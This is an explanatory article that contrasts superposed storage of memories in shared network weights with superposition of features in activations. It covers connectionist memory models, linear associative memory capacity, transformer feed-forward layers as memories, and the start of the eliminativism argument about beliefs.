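# Superposed storage in shared weights and superposition of features in activations

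## Weights, activations and two claims called superposition

An artificial neural network is made of many simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network can do a task such as recognising a face or predicting the next word of a text. Two claims about how such networks hold information are called superposition. Connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with neural networks in the 1980s, claimed that a network stores many memories on top of one another in the same connection strengths. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, claim that a layer of units represents more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions (roughly, more than it has units). The older claim is about what a network keeps from one input to the next, while the newer one is about its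 state as it processes a single input.

### From input to activation

Each unit has an activation, a number that depends on the current input. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule that one unit's influence on another is the sender's activation times the weight of the connection. For example, a sender with activation 1 contributes 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit adds up the contributions it receives and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

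Units come in layers, and a table of weights, the weight matrix $W$, leads from one layer to the next. It has a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit. If $x$ is the list of activations in the first layer, the totals in the second are $y = Wx$ and its activations are $\text{ReLU}(y)$. Most networks also add a constant to each total, so that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes the whole step as $\sigma(Wx + b)$. Here the constants are zero. Take two sending units, two receiving units and

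$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(3, 1)$ the first total is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$ and the second is $1 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 2$. Both are positive, so the activations are $(5, 2)$. For the input $(1, 3)$ the totals are 7 and −2, and the ReLU turns them into $(7, 0)$.

Jordan (1986), in *An Introduction to Linear Algebra in Parallel Distributed Processing*, points out that $Wx$ is also a weighted sum of the columns of $W$: three times $(1, 1)$ plus one times $(2, -1)$ is again $(5, 2)$. In this view, each sending unit contributes its column of outgoing weights, scaled by its activation. Jordan also shows that the activation function matters because, without it, two layers with matrices $N$ and $M$ compute the same function as one layer with the matrix $MN$.

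### What stays and what passes

Both inputs in the example went through the same four weights but produced different activations. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, while its activations are computed for one input and overwritten by the next. There are also usually far fewer activations than weights. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, connecting every unit in one layer of 100 to every unit in another layer of 100 takes 10,000 weights, but the receiving layer has only 100 activations.

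McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, built a theory of human memory on this division. Their model is a module of units in which every unit connects to every other. The module receives a pattern from outside, and its units pass signals to one another for 50 cycles, long enough for the activations to settle. The settled pattern is the mental state. Each weight then changes a little, and these changes together are the memory trace. They write that "patterns of activation come and go, leaving traces behind when they have passed." In their smallest demonstration, with eight units, a pattern is a list of eight numbers and its trace is a list of 56 changes, one for each connection.

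A trace in this sense is a change that lets the module rebuild the whole pattern when part of it comes back as a cue. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of PDP* (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the connectionists' name for their programme), made this their main contrast with other models of memory, in which recall means finding a stored copy and moving it into a working store. On their account, the network stores no patterns, only the connection strengths that can re-create them. It doesn't need to look anything up, because every signal already passes through the weights that hold the knowledge.

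Unlike most networks now in use, the 1985 model never stops learning. Its weights change after every input, and the trace each input leaves fades quickly at first and then more slowly. A present-day language model typically learns first and then runs with its weights frozen. In both cases, the change to the weights lasts longer than the activations that caused it.

### Directions, overlap and readout

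A list of $n$ numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with $n$ axes. The activations of a layer form such a vector, with one axis for each unit. Interpretability researchers usually take a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, to be a direction in this space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which gave the modern claim its standard form, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the directions for gender and royalty in the vectors that some models assign to words. They found "feature" hard to define and offered three working definitions.

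The dot product, which Jordan calls the inner product, compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ it is 1. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.707, so the angle is 45 degrees. For vectors of fixed length, the dot product is largest when they point in the same direction and most negative when they point in opposite directions. It is zero when they are at right angles, or orthogonal. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can all be orthogonal to one another. The total that a unit computes is the dot product of its incoming weights and the activations that reach it, so it measures how far the input points along the weights.

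The dot product of an activation vector with a feature's direction serves as a readout of that feature's value. Suppose a layer represents two features along directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1, and on some input the features have the values 2 and 3. The activation vector is $h = 2a + 3b$. If $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the readouts are exactly 2 and 3. If $b$ is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$, its dot product with $a$ is 0.6, the activation vector is $(3.8, 2.4)$, and the readouts are 3.8 and 4.2. Each readout is the true value plus 0.6 times the other feature's value. This error is called interference, or crosstalk in the literature on memory.

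Two features can share units without any such error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the modern work, by rotating a pair of orthogonal directions through 45 degrees. Both units then respond to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and the network has lost nothing. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is therefore weak evidence of overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same caution.

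### The outer product as a trace

The dot product makes two vectors into a single number. The outer product makes them into a matrix, and it gives the simplest form that a memory trace can take. One of the illustrations in *The Appeal of PDP* is a network that responds to the sight of a rose with the pattern for its smell. Let the sight be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the smell $u = (2, -1)$, and multiply every entry of $u$ by every entry of $v$:

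$$uv^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ -0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this as the weight matrix and no activation function, the sight $(0.6, 0.8)$ produces the smell, $(2, -1)$. For any input $x$, the output is $u$ multiplied by the dot product of $v$ and $x$, so the amount of the smell in the output depends on how far the input points along the sight of the rose. The input $(1, 0)$ produces 0.6 times the smell, and $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is orthogonal to the sight, produces the zero vector. The recall is exact because $v$ has length 1, which Jordan requires for this purpose. All four weights take part in the recall, and each depends on one entry of the sight and one of the smell.

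Learning can produce such a matrix. Hebb's rule, based on Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal, changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activations of the two units it connects. Together, these changes form a matrix proportional to the outer product of the two activation patterns. McClelland and Rumelhart used the later delta rule, which replaces the receiving unit's activation with its error. Their trace is therefore the outer product of a pattern of errors and a pattern of activations, without the entries that would connect a unit to itself.

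### The two claims

Superposed storage is the claim that a network encodes many items in the same set of weights, with each weight serving many items. If $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on are the traces of the separate items, the network's weights are

$$W = T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

Activation superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and so on are the directions, and $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on are the values of the features on the current input, the layer's activations are

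$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the second sum uses at most $k$ features, none with a negative value, to approximate any activation vector the network can produce.

A matrix is also a list of numbers, so both equations describe sums of vectors, which may be why both are called superposition. But a trace is a change to the weights, so for the layers of 100 units above it has 10,000 dimensions, while a feature direction has 100. Every trace is present in $W$ for every input, even an unrelated one, whereas the terms of $h$ depend on the input. On a given input most of the feature values are zero. If they weren't, the overlaps would make the features very hard to read.

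Even the word "overlap" means something different in each claim. Stored items overlap when they use the same connections, and they can do this without harm. In the eight-unit demonstration of 1985, the module learned two patterns in one set of weights, and learning the second did not affect its response to the first. Features overlap when the dot product of their directions is not zero. When two such features are both present, a plain dot-product readout of one also picks up the other.

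The two claims are also easy to confuse because both involve the weights. In the small network that Elhage and colleagues studied, the layer's activations are $h = Wx$, where $x$ lists the values of the features. The activations are therefore a sum of the columns of $W$, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and these columns are the feature directions. Training fixes the directions, which last as long as the weights do, while the sum lasts only for the current input.

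Researchers have noticed that the word "superposition" is ambiguous, but they haven't agreed on how to divide up its meanings. The related-work section of *Toy Models of Superposition* traces the word to two separate origins in neural network research. One is the paper's own "feature level" idea, and the other is a "model level" idea from Cheung and colleagues, who asked whether one set of parameters could represent several completely independent models. Shi and colleagues exclude parameter superposition from their survey, along with other methods for combining trained models in one set of weights. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), which studies networks that learn several arithmetic tasks at once, uses "parameter-space superposition" to mean that several learned algorithms coexist in overlapping parts of the space that the weights move through in training. None of these is quite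 the 1985 claim, in which the stored items are single memories rather than whole models or algorithms.

The modern claim does descend from connectionist ideas, but from those about activations rather than weights. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, in which a thing is represented by a pattern across many units rather than by a unit of its own.

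### What the evidence is evidence for

Much of the recent work on activation superposition relies on sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that fit a large set of directions so that each activation vector is a sum of a few of them. As Levine describes it, the method starts with only the observed activation vectors and has to infer both the directions and the feature values. The directions it finds are often easier to interpret than single units. Because the method uses only activations, this result most obviously bears on the claim about activ ​ation superposition, rather than the one about weights. It is not a straightforward test of that claim, however, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

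It is also unclear whether success with activations has any bearing on superposed storage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists hold that a network stores information non-symbolically in its weights. Some philosophers went further and argued that the weights hold what a network knows only as a whole, so that no part of them could be removed, or found at work, for one item alone. The method separates the sum $h$ into features and never examines the weights $W$, so its success does not by itself refute this view. But the weights produce the activations, so if the activations can be separated into features, something about the weights must make this possible. Whether that something is a separate part for each item is still an open question.

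## How many memories can share the same connection weights

The outer product of the rose's smell and its sight stores one association. To store a second in the same weights, a network adds a second outer product to the first. Call the pattern that serves as the cue the key, $k$, and the pattern it should bring back the value, $v$. After several pairs the weights are

$$W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + v_3k_3^T + \dots$$

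and the key $k_1$ produces

$$Wk_1 = (k_1 \cdot k_1)\,v_1 + (k_2 \cdot k_1)\,v_2 + (k_3 \cdot k_1)\,v_3 + \dots$$

If $k_1$ has length 1, the first term is exactly the value stored with it. The other terms are interference. Each adds another stored value to the output, scaled by the dot product of that value's key with $k_1$, and is zero only if the two keys are orthogonal.

### Two associations in eight weights

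Take four sending units and two receiving units, so that there are eight weights. The keys are $k_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$ and $k_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, which are orthogonal and have length 1. The values are $v_1 = (1,1)$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)$. The two traces and their sum are

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

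Each association changes all eight weights. Yet $k_1$ produces $(1,1)$ and $k_2$ produces $(1,-1)$, so both values come back exactly.

Half of the weights in the sum $W$ are zero, because the two traces cancelled there, and each receiving unit seems to have its own pair of senders. Someone who saw only $W$ could easily describe it as two small independent circuits, and would find no sign of the two stored pairs. The circuits don't correspond to the two memories, and damage to one weight can spoil both. If the top left weight is set to zero, $k_1$ produces $(0.5, 1)$ and $k_2$ produces $(0.5, -1)$.

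Changing one sign in the second key gives $k_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,-1)$. Its dot product with $k_1$ is then ½, so $k_1$ produces $v_1 + \tfrac12 v_2 = (1.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(1, 1)$.

This error comes from the way the traces were made, and other weights avoid it. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 2/3 & 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

retrieves both values exactly from the overlapping keys. The delta rule gets there by small corrections. Suppose the first pair is already in the weights when the second arrives. The new key produces $(0.5, 0.5)$ where it should produce $(1, -1)$, so the error is $(0.5, -1.5)$. The rule adds the outer product of this error and the key. The second pair now comes back exactly, but $k_1$ produces $(1.25, 0.25)$. Presenting the first pair again repairs that and slightly spoils the second. Each further round cuts the remaining error to a quarter.

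With plain outer products, an item leaves the same trace whatever else the network has learned, but the delta rule's correction makes the trace depend on what the weights already produce for that key. The second pair's trace would therefore have been different if the first pair had not been stored. New learning can also disturb old items, and Andy Clark argued in *Superpositional connectionism* that superposed storage makes the most difference during such later learning.

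Teuvo Kohonen, James Anderson, Shun-ichi Amari and Kaoru Nakano each published a memory of this kind in 1972. Kohonen's "correlation matrix memory" is the sum of outer products above. David Willshaw and colleagues had described a version with binary weights in 1969. McClelland and Rumelhart said that their model drew heavily on the work of Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton, and they counted Kohonen among the pioneers of this class of models. They chose the delta rule because it corrects errors, rather than Hebb's rule, which Anderson had used until shortly before.

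### The 1985 module

In McClelland and Rumelhart's module, a pattern is its own value, because a part of it serves as the cue for the whole. Activations lie between −1 and 1. On each cycle a unit adds the input from outside the module, $e_i$, to the input from the other units, $n_i$. A positive total pushes its activation towards 1, a negative one pushes it towards −1, and a steady decay pulls it back towards zero. When the activations have settled, the weight to unit $i$ from unit $j$ changes by

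$$\Delta w_{ij} = S\,(e_i - n_i)\,a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the sender's activation and $S$ sets the size of the step. Learning stops when the other units supply by themselves what the outside world was supplying.

Repeated presentation leads to weights that perfectly predict the external input to each unit from the other units' activations, if such weights exist. Often they don't, because the input to each unit must be predictable as a weighted sum of those activations across the whole set of patterns. McClelland and Rumelhart thought many sets of patterns would not meet this requirement unless the coding was "context sensitive", meaning that the units standing for one aspect of a stimulus also reflect its other aspects.

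Their eight-unit demonstration works much like the eight weights above. After ten presentations of the first pattern, all 56 connections had the same strength and differed only in sign. Given only the first four values, the module filled in the other four with the right signs, at an activation of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the ones it was given. When the last value had the wrong sign, the module reduced that unit's activation to 0.1. Learning the second pattern then doubled the 24 weights on which the two patterns agreed and brought the other 32 to zero.

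### Learning what dogs look like

The model addresses how people can learn a general category and still remember particular members of it. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed that people sometimes classify the prototype of a category, its central example, better than the examples they have actually seen. This suggested that memory stores an abstract summary. By the early 1980s, other psychologists had found that performance often depends on how closely a test item resembles one particular earlier experience. They proposed that memory stores every experience separately, and that apparent abstractions arise when people draw on many stored experiences at once.

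In McClelland and Rumelhart's first simulation, a hypothetical boy sees fifty dogs, each once and each with a different name. The module had 24 units, eight for the name and sixteen for the dog's appearance. The visual prototype was a random string of +1s and −1s, and each dog was a copy in which every value had a 0.2 chance of being flipped, so a typical dog differed from the prototype in about three places. The weights changed after each dog, and most of that change decayed before the next one. At the end, the module could complete the prototype from a part of it, and it responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it. It had learned no link between the prototype and any name.

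Simple addition explains most of this. In the Hebbian version, each dog adds the product of two units' values to the weight between them. For two visual units, that product matches the prototype's when neither or both of the values have been flipped, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Each dog therefore moves the weight in the prototype's direction by 0.36 on average, and fifty dogs move it by 18. The random part grows only with the square root of the number of dogs and comes to about 7. The weight between a name unit and a visual unit has only the random part. The module needs no separate step to form a summary, because what the dogs have in common adds up while their individual differences mostly cancel.

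A second simulation put three categories in one module. The visual prototypes for dog and cat had a correlation of 0.5, the one for bagel was orthogonal to both, and the three names were orthogonal to one another. The module was trained on fifty distortions of each name-picture pair, with a flip probability of 0.1. Each name then retrieved the right picture and each picture the right name, with no visible mixing of cat and dog. The module also learned the three pictures when trained without names, although a fragment common to dog and cat produced a blend.

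In the simulation that best answers the psychological question, a boy repeatedly meets two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, as well as other dogs in the park that his father just calls "dog". After fifty rounds, "Rover" and "Fido" each retrieved the picture of that dog, and "dog" retrieved the prototype. Rover differed from the prototype in only one visual value, but the delta rule had put strong weights between that unit and the name units that distinguish "Rover" from "dog". A repeated exception stays in the summed weight changes because it keeps producing the same error until the weights correct it.

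### How well the module matched people

The most detailed comparison with human data uses seven experiments by Bruce Whittlesea. His subjects copied five-letter strings, each a distortion of a prototype string, and later tried to identify briefly flashed strings. McClelland and Rumelhart gave a 20-unit module the corresponding patterns, with four units per letter, and ran each experiment six times in different random orders. In the first experiment, people's letter identification improved after training by 27 percentage points for the training strings, 16 points for new strings equally far from the prototype, and 3 points for quite different strings. The module's scores, scaled to be comparable, were 0.24, 0.15 and −0.05. Whenever two kinds of string differed in one of Whittlesea's experiments, they differed in the same direction in the simulation.

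The simulations also show when the prototype scores highest. Whittlesea hadn't tested the prototype in these conditions, and he hadn't run the second condition, so the table gives only the module's scores.

| Training strings | Score for the prototype | Score for training strings |
|---|---|---|
| Five strings two letters from the prototype, three times each | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Five strings one letter from the prototype | 0.28 | 0.24 |
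| Fifteen strings two letters from the prototype, once each | 0.25 | 0.18 |

A few examples stay distinct if they are far from the prototype and repeated often. If the examples are close to the prototype, or if there are many of them, what they have in common dominates. The same learning rule and set of weights produce both results, so McClelland and Rumelhart saw no need to choose between abstraction and memory for specific examples.

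The agreement is good, but they had some freedom in getting it because they chose the scale of the scores and the coding of the letters. They admitted that how strongly the module favours the prototype depends on how much the coded patterns overlap, and that nobody had a principled way to assign patterns to stimuli. The model fits a 1981 experiment by Douglas Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel only if the coding is context sensitive. In that experiment, people learned categories that no weighted sum of separate features can tell apart.

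There is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to read the storage off the behaviour. McClelland and Rumelhart's rivals also superposed traces, but at retrieval. In a linear memory this makes no difference to the output, because

$$(v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + \dots)\,x = (k_1 \cdot x)\,v_1 + (k_2 \cdot x)\,v_2 + \dots$$

On the left, the memory adds the traces together and then applies the total to the cue $x$. On the right, it keeps a list of pairs, compares the cue with every key, and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. Both give the same answer for every cue. McClelland and Rumelhart conceded that in most of their simulations, separate-storage models made the same predictions as theirs. They wrote that they would have given up their model if an experiment had separated the effects of different memories.

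McClelland and Rumelhart had two other reasons for preferring to add memories together when they are stored. One was that it saves space. A list of fifty dogs takes 1,200 numbers and grows with every dog, while a 24-unit module has 552 connections however many dogs it stores. The other was that people seem to learn more from an event when they don't already expect it, for instance when practice is spaced out enough for them to forget. An error-correcting rule predicts this. A store that simply copies each event doesn't, although one could presumably add such a rule to it. Neither reason is direct evidence that human memories share connections, as the module's memories do by design.

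### Where the room runs out

If a network must return arbitrary values exactly, it can hold at most as many associations as it has sending units, because no key can be a weighted sum of the others. The small network above could hold four. A system that only has to pick the best match from a fixed list can tolerate some error in the output. When overlapping keys made $k_1$ produce $(1.5, 0.5)$, the output had a dot product of 2 with the right value and 1 with the wrong one, so such a system would still have picked the right value.

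Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the limit under this looser standard. They considered a network with $d$ sending and $d$ receiving units that has to store $n$ pairs of random keys and values, all of length about 1. Each key must give its own value a higher score than any of the other $n - 1$ values. For large networks, some set of weights can do this if $d^2$ is greater than $2n \log n$ (natural logarithm), and no set can if it is smaller.

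A rough argument gives the same formula. In a sum of outer products, each stored pair changes a wrong value's score by an amount of typical size $1/d$ and random sign. Over $n$ pairs, these changes add up to about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The highest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ times the typical one, while the right value scores about 1. So the highest wrong score equals the right one when $\sqrt{2n \log n}/d = 1$.

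For $d = 1{,}000$ the formula puts the limit near 46,500 associations in a million weights, or about 21 weights for each. This is far more than the thousand keys that could be mutually orthogonal, so reaching it requires tolerating some interference. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) likewise states that random, overlapping vectors allow storage close to the number of parameters, which strictly orthogonal vectors don't.

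Other choices of weights can store more associations than the plain sum of outer products. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum works when $d^2$ exceeds $8n \log n$, which for the same network is about 13,000 associations. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the limit of $2n \log n$ by a different method and explain how the best weights differ. In the plain sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely, so some win by a large margin while others lose. The best weights raise the score of each right answer to just above the level that its strongest competitor is likely to reach. The traces are therefore no longer independent, because the strength each association needs depends on all the others.

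Past the limit, the memory gets worse gradually. If $n$ grows in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithm, no linear memory can rank every correct value first, but the correct value can still rank near the top. A system with a fixed number of separate slots would instead keep some items perfectly and have no room for the rest.

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, holds far fewer items than a linear memory. Every unit connects to every other, as in the 1985 module, and the network should settle into a stored pattern when it starts near one. With $d$ units it can store about $0.14d$ random patterns, or about 140 for a thousand units. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Hopfield network has to restore all $d$ values of a pattern, while a linear memory only has to select one item from a list. The gap is smaller when measured in information. At their limits, a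 thousand-unit Hopfield network holds about 0.14 bits per entry of its weight matrix, and a linear memory holds about 0.72.

Some later variants of the Hopfield network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with $d$. The version that resembles the attention mechanism of current language models stores its patterns as a list. At retrieval, it compares the cue with every pattern and combines the patterns, giving the best matches the most weight. Its capacity therefore does not show how many memories can share a fixed set of weights.

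### Van Gelder's definition and two properties often confused with it

In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), the philosopher Tim van Gelder examined what connectionists meant by calling their representations "distributed" and concluded that the essence of distribution is superposition. In a 1991 paper, he defined two items as superposed if the same resources represent both. His examples, as quoted in LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, include "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights" and different items stored as patterns of activity over the same units. Only the first example is superposed storage. The second resembles activation superposition but is a weaker condition, because patterns that share all their units can still be orthogonal.

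In van Gelder's sense, superposition means that one part serves several items. People often confuse this with each item being spread over many parts, which he called being extended. Spreading makes a memory resistant to damage, but it does not require items to share parts. If the two keys in the small example had been $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, scaled to length 1, each trace would have covered four weights and no weight would have served both associations. Items can also share a part without being spread, since a single weight of 73 could store a 7 and a 3.

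The third property is that every part carries every item equally. *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder's later encyclopedia entry, lists it separately as equipotentiality. The small example with orthogonal keys has this property, since every entry of both traces is ½ or −½. So do the weights that the 1985 module acquired for its first pattern. The module that learned about Rover lacks it, because its knowledge of what sets Rover apart depends mostly on the strong weights from a single visual unit, even though those weights also help recall the other dogs. A network can therefore have superposed storage throughout while some weights matter much more to one item than to another.

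Van Gelder also said that superposition comes in degrees. A network might use only some of its weights for a given item, or use each weight for three items rather than three thousand. The degree depends on what one counts as a resource. In the encyclopedia entry, he conceded that it may have been a mistake to define distribution by which resources represent which items, as he had done again in 1992.

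Michael Dawson, whose textbook is the source of the LibreTexts page, raises a different objection. Older symbolic theories also represent many concepts with one shared stock of features, so they too count as superposed on van Gelder's definition. If so, the definition doesn't distinguish connectionism from its rivals, but that hardly matters for how a given network stores its items. His other point, which matters more, comes from a 2005 experiment in which he and two colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units (units between the input and the output) on a logic problem, then removed the units one at a time. The loss was more severe and more specific when the removed unit had a more specialised role. Training had left some roles fairly local, though the network's design didn't require it.

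### Transformers as associative memories

Current language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between words and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each word's activations separately. A simple feed-forward layer has $m$ hidden units. If $a_j$ lists the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ its outgoing weights, and $\phi$ is the activation function, the layer computes

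$$\phi(a_1 \cdot x)\,b_1 + \phi(a_2 \cdot x)\,b_2 + \dots + \phi(a_m \cdot x)\,b_m.$$

This has the same form as the list in the earlier equation, with the hidden units as entries. *Locas* (2026) calls the layer a soft look-up table whose capacity is proportional to $m$. If each entry held one fact, there would be little superposed storage, because each fact would have its own hidden unit and weights.

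Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, argue that language models can't store just one fact per hidden unit, because they would hold too few facts. Suppose that a layer receives and returns 1,000 activations and that choosing the right answer takes 20 bits. Each hidden unit has 2,000 weights, so one fact per unit comes to 0.01 bits per weight. Measurements on trained transformers give about 2 bits per weight. Unless the measured facts are stored elsewhere in the network, each hidden unit must help store many of them. Garcia and colleagues also built feed-forward layers from a formula, without training. The number of facts these layers store grows as $P/\log P$ for $P$ parameters, which matches the best possible growth. Each fact adds an outer product to the layer's outgoing weights.

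They also proved something more general. Take any feed-forward layer and a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_F$ for which it gives outputs $y_1, \dots, y_F$. Then the layer's output for any $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{F}\left[K(x_1, z)\,y_1 + K(x_2, z)\,y_2 + \dots + K(x_F, z)\,y_F\right],$$

where $K$ measures how similar two inputs look to the hidden units, after a correction for the overlaps among the examples. The correction does much the same job as the delta rule did for the two overlapping keys. So a trained layer behaves exactly like a memory that has stored those examples by adding outer products.

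The theorem shows that any feed-forward layer can be described as superposed storage, with its weights written as a sum of one trace per example, as long as the examples are varied enough to exercise all the hidden units in different ways. This is true even if the weights are random, or if the layer is trained but the examples weren't in its training data. Different examples give different traces with the same total, so the theorem doesn't establish that the weights really are a sum of one trace per fact. The work on splitting weights addresses which description, if any, picks out what the layer learned.

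Garcia and colleagues put fact-storing layers into a small transformer and found that recall became reliable only when the right answers outscored the others by a clear margin, a condition the capacity formulas leave out. The margin matters because the key in a transformer comes from an attention layer and is always slightly noisy, so a right answer with only a tiny lead is often not recalled. A linear memory filled to its limit has no such margin, so a transformer can use fewer facts than its weights could hold.

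### Bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a whole model can store. They trained small transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them well only by memorising them. They measured the amount memorised as the number of bits saved by using the trained model's probabilities to compress the strings. As the data grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

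An earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies and found that a model stored about 2 bits per parameter when it saw each fact a thousand times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact a hundred times. Researchers now treat these figures as fairly dependable. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's undisclosed parameter count from its knowledge of facts.

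Such averages reveal little about whether facts share weights. At 2 bits per parameter, a 20-bit fact takes up the equivalent of ten weights, whether it is spread over a billion weights along with all the others or has ten weights to itself. The measurements rule out very wasteful schemes, such as one hidden unit per fact, but telling the remaining possibilities apart requires altering weights and seeing which facts change.

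Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that the number of facts a model can store is simply proportional to its number of parameters. They trained one-layer transformers on random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France) and looked for the narrowest model that could memorise a whole set. Across 11 sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of attention and feed-forward weights, which are used for every fact, grows as the square of the width, so it rises very slowly as facts are added. The researchers attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to too little training and tuning.

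Taken alone, the result overstates how many facts share the same weights, because these models also have an embedding table that grew with the number of facts. The table gives each entity and each relation its own row of trained weights. Random facts can't be compressed, so storing $N$ of them takes at least $N$ times the bits needed for one, while a weight of fixed precision holds only a fixed number of bits. For large $N$, the attention and feed-forward weights are therefore too few to hold all the facts, and most of the information must be in the embedding table. All the facts about Paris can share the row for Paris, but facts that don't involve Paris don't use it.

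## The argument that shared weights leave no separate beliefs

When a network recalls one memory from superposed storage, it uses weights that also hold its other memories. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, saw in this a threat to the ordinary idea of a belief. Folk psychology is the philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Eliminativism holds that the beliefs and desires in these explanations don't exist, any more than witches do, or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The argument goes from a kind of network to eliminativism in four steps:

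1. People ordinarily take a belief to be a functionally discrete state that has a meaning and that causes other beliefs and actions.
2. Some networks store all their information across the same weights, and no part of such a network is one particular belief.
3. If these networks are the right account of human memory, nothing in a person's memory is a belief in the ordinary sense.
4. What the networks have instead is too unlike a belief to be the same thing under a better description, so in that case there are no beliefs.

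Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like these networks, people don't have beliefs. They didn't argue that it does work this way, and thought it was too early to tell. They also pointed out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the argument to reject the networks as models of human memory. They expected critics of connectionism such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn to like the argument for that reason.

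### What people ordinarily take a belief to be

Stich calls the assumptions in the first step propositional modularity. One is that beliefs have the effects they do because of what they mean. For example, someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically come to believe that the train will be late.

Another assumption is that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He must know something about cars and refrigerators to have this belief, but given that background, he can gain or lose it by itself. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, qualified this. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.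 Egan therefore thought that beliefs probably come and go in small clusters, and she was willing to grant the assumption in that form.

The most important assumption is that a person can use a belief on one occasion and hold it without using it on another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season, and also that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough for him to conclude this. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he used one belief, the other or both, even if he has held both for years.

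Older models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node without changing the rest of the network. A search through the network may also end without reaching that node.

### Networks A and B

The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. First, they spread each piece of information over many weights and biases (the constants that most networks add to each unit's total). Second, their hidden units don't stand for anything people have a ready word for. Paul Smolensky calls this "subsymbolic", and the numbers in the models he describes in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Third, their designers offer them as psychological theories, not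 just as accounts of how brain tissue carries out some other psychological theory, since that other theory could still contain beliefs.

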